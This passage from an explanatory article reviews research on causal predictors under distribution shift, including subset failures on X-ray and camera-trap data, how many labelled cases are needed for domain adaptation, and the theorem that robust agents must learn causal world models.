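For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 on the full test data and −0.60 on the subset. The search was designed to produce negative correlations, but the researchers chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive trend, and subsets of the most misclassified cases had correlations near zero, so the method wasn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled images. It also doesn't find a large subset in every dataset, as the sketches show.

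The examples in each subset share some recognisable features. On the wildlife cameras, the selected pictures included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training pictures. In the X-ray task, models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. This is good evidence that the averages hide real failures, though it doesn't identify the feature responsible for each failure or show that a causal predictor would have avoided it.

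### Using a few labelled cases

The predictors discussed so far had no labelled data from the new conditions. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask when causal knowledge helps if a few labelled data points are available. In their example, a model predicts skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. One symptom looks different in the new population, and another may. Using only the causes of the disease is safe, but it ignores useful information if the second symptom is stable. A few labelled patients from the new population can help decide whether to use that symptom.

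For linear predictors, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed from the new conditions to identify the best candidate is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between that candidate and its rivals. With fewer cases, no algorithm can reliably get the benefit of the best candidate, even with unlimited data from the old conditions. In the linear example, the causal predictor beats the average by 2.5 when b is −1 but by only about 0.095 when b is 0.3, so telling them apart takes about 26 times as many cases when b is 0.3.

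The theorem implies that causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts, where a few labels are enough to confirm which predictor to trust. It offers little under small shifts and is hard to exploit there. Kostin and colleagues give two more reasons why ordinary training so often beats invariant methods on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually don't identify the invariant features, and those features may be weak predictors anyway.

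### What an agent robust to every shift must know

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that does well under many shifts must have learned an approximate causal model.

Their proof recovers the model from changes in the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent must predict whether Y is 0 or 1 without seeing any inputs, but knows how someone has altered the environment. That person sets X to 1 with probability p and otherwise forces Y to be 0. If setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability q, then Y is 1 with probability pq, and an optimal agent predicts 1 only when pq is above one half. An observer who sees the prediction switch at p = 0.625 can infer that q is 0.8. Repeating the test with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y.

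With enough mixtures of this kind, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for everything that affects the agent's success. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction's errors grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under any such shift.

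The assumptions are strong. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe, and the best decision must depend on the state of the environment. The result can fail for a few finely tuned environments, and it covers only decisions that don't alter the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses. Richens and Everitt expected that this last restriction could be removed. Judging by its title, a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, covers the case they left out. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites that paper and *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and David Abel.

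All of this is consistent with the tabular results. Nastl and Hardt tested their predictors on a small number of natural shifts, and doing well on those doesn't require a complete causal model. An agent with a causal model can also use variables that aren't causes of Y. If it knows b has become −1, it can predict Y with (X₁ − X₂)/2, for an error of 0.5, while the predictor limited to causes still has an error of 1.

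However, the theorem has no bearing on description length. It shows that the agent's decisions across all shifts contain the same information as a causal model, but the agent need not store this information compactly. A giant lookup table with the right decision for every shift would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such an agent, which is impossible if the training data don't identify the causal model.

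*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared models with and without a causal graph in simulations of several interacting agents. When the models could observe everything, the graph made no direct difference to their errors in altered environments. It helped when they could observe only part of the scene, by limiting how errors spread, and when the layout changed. When only the agents' behaviour changed, the two kinds of model performed about equally well.
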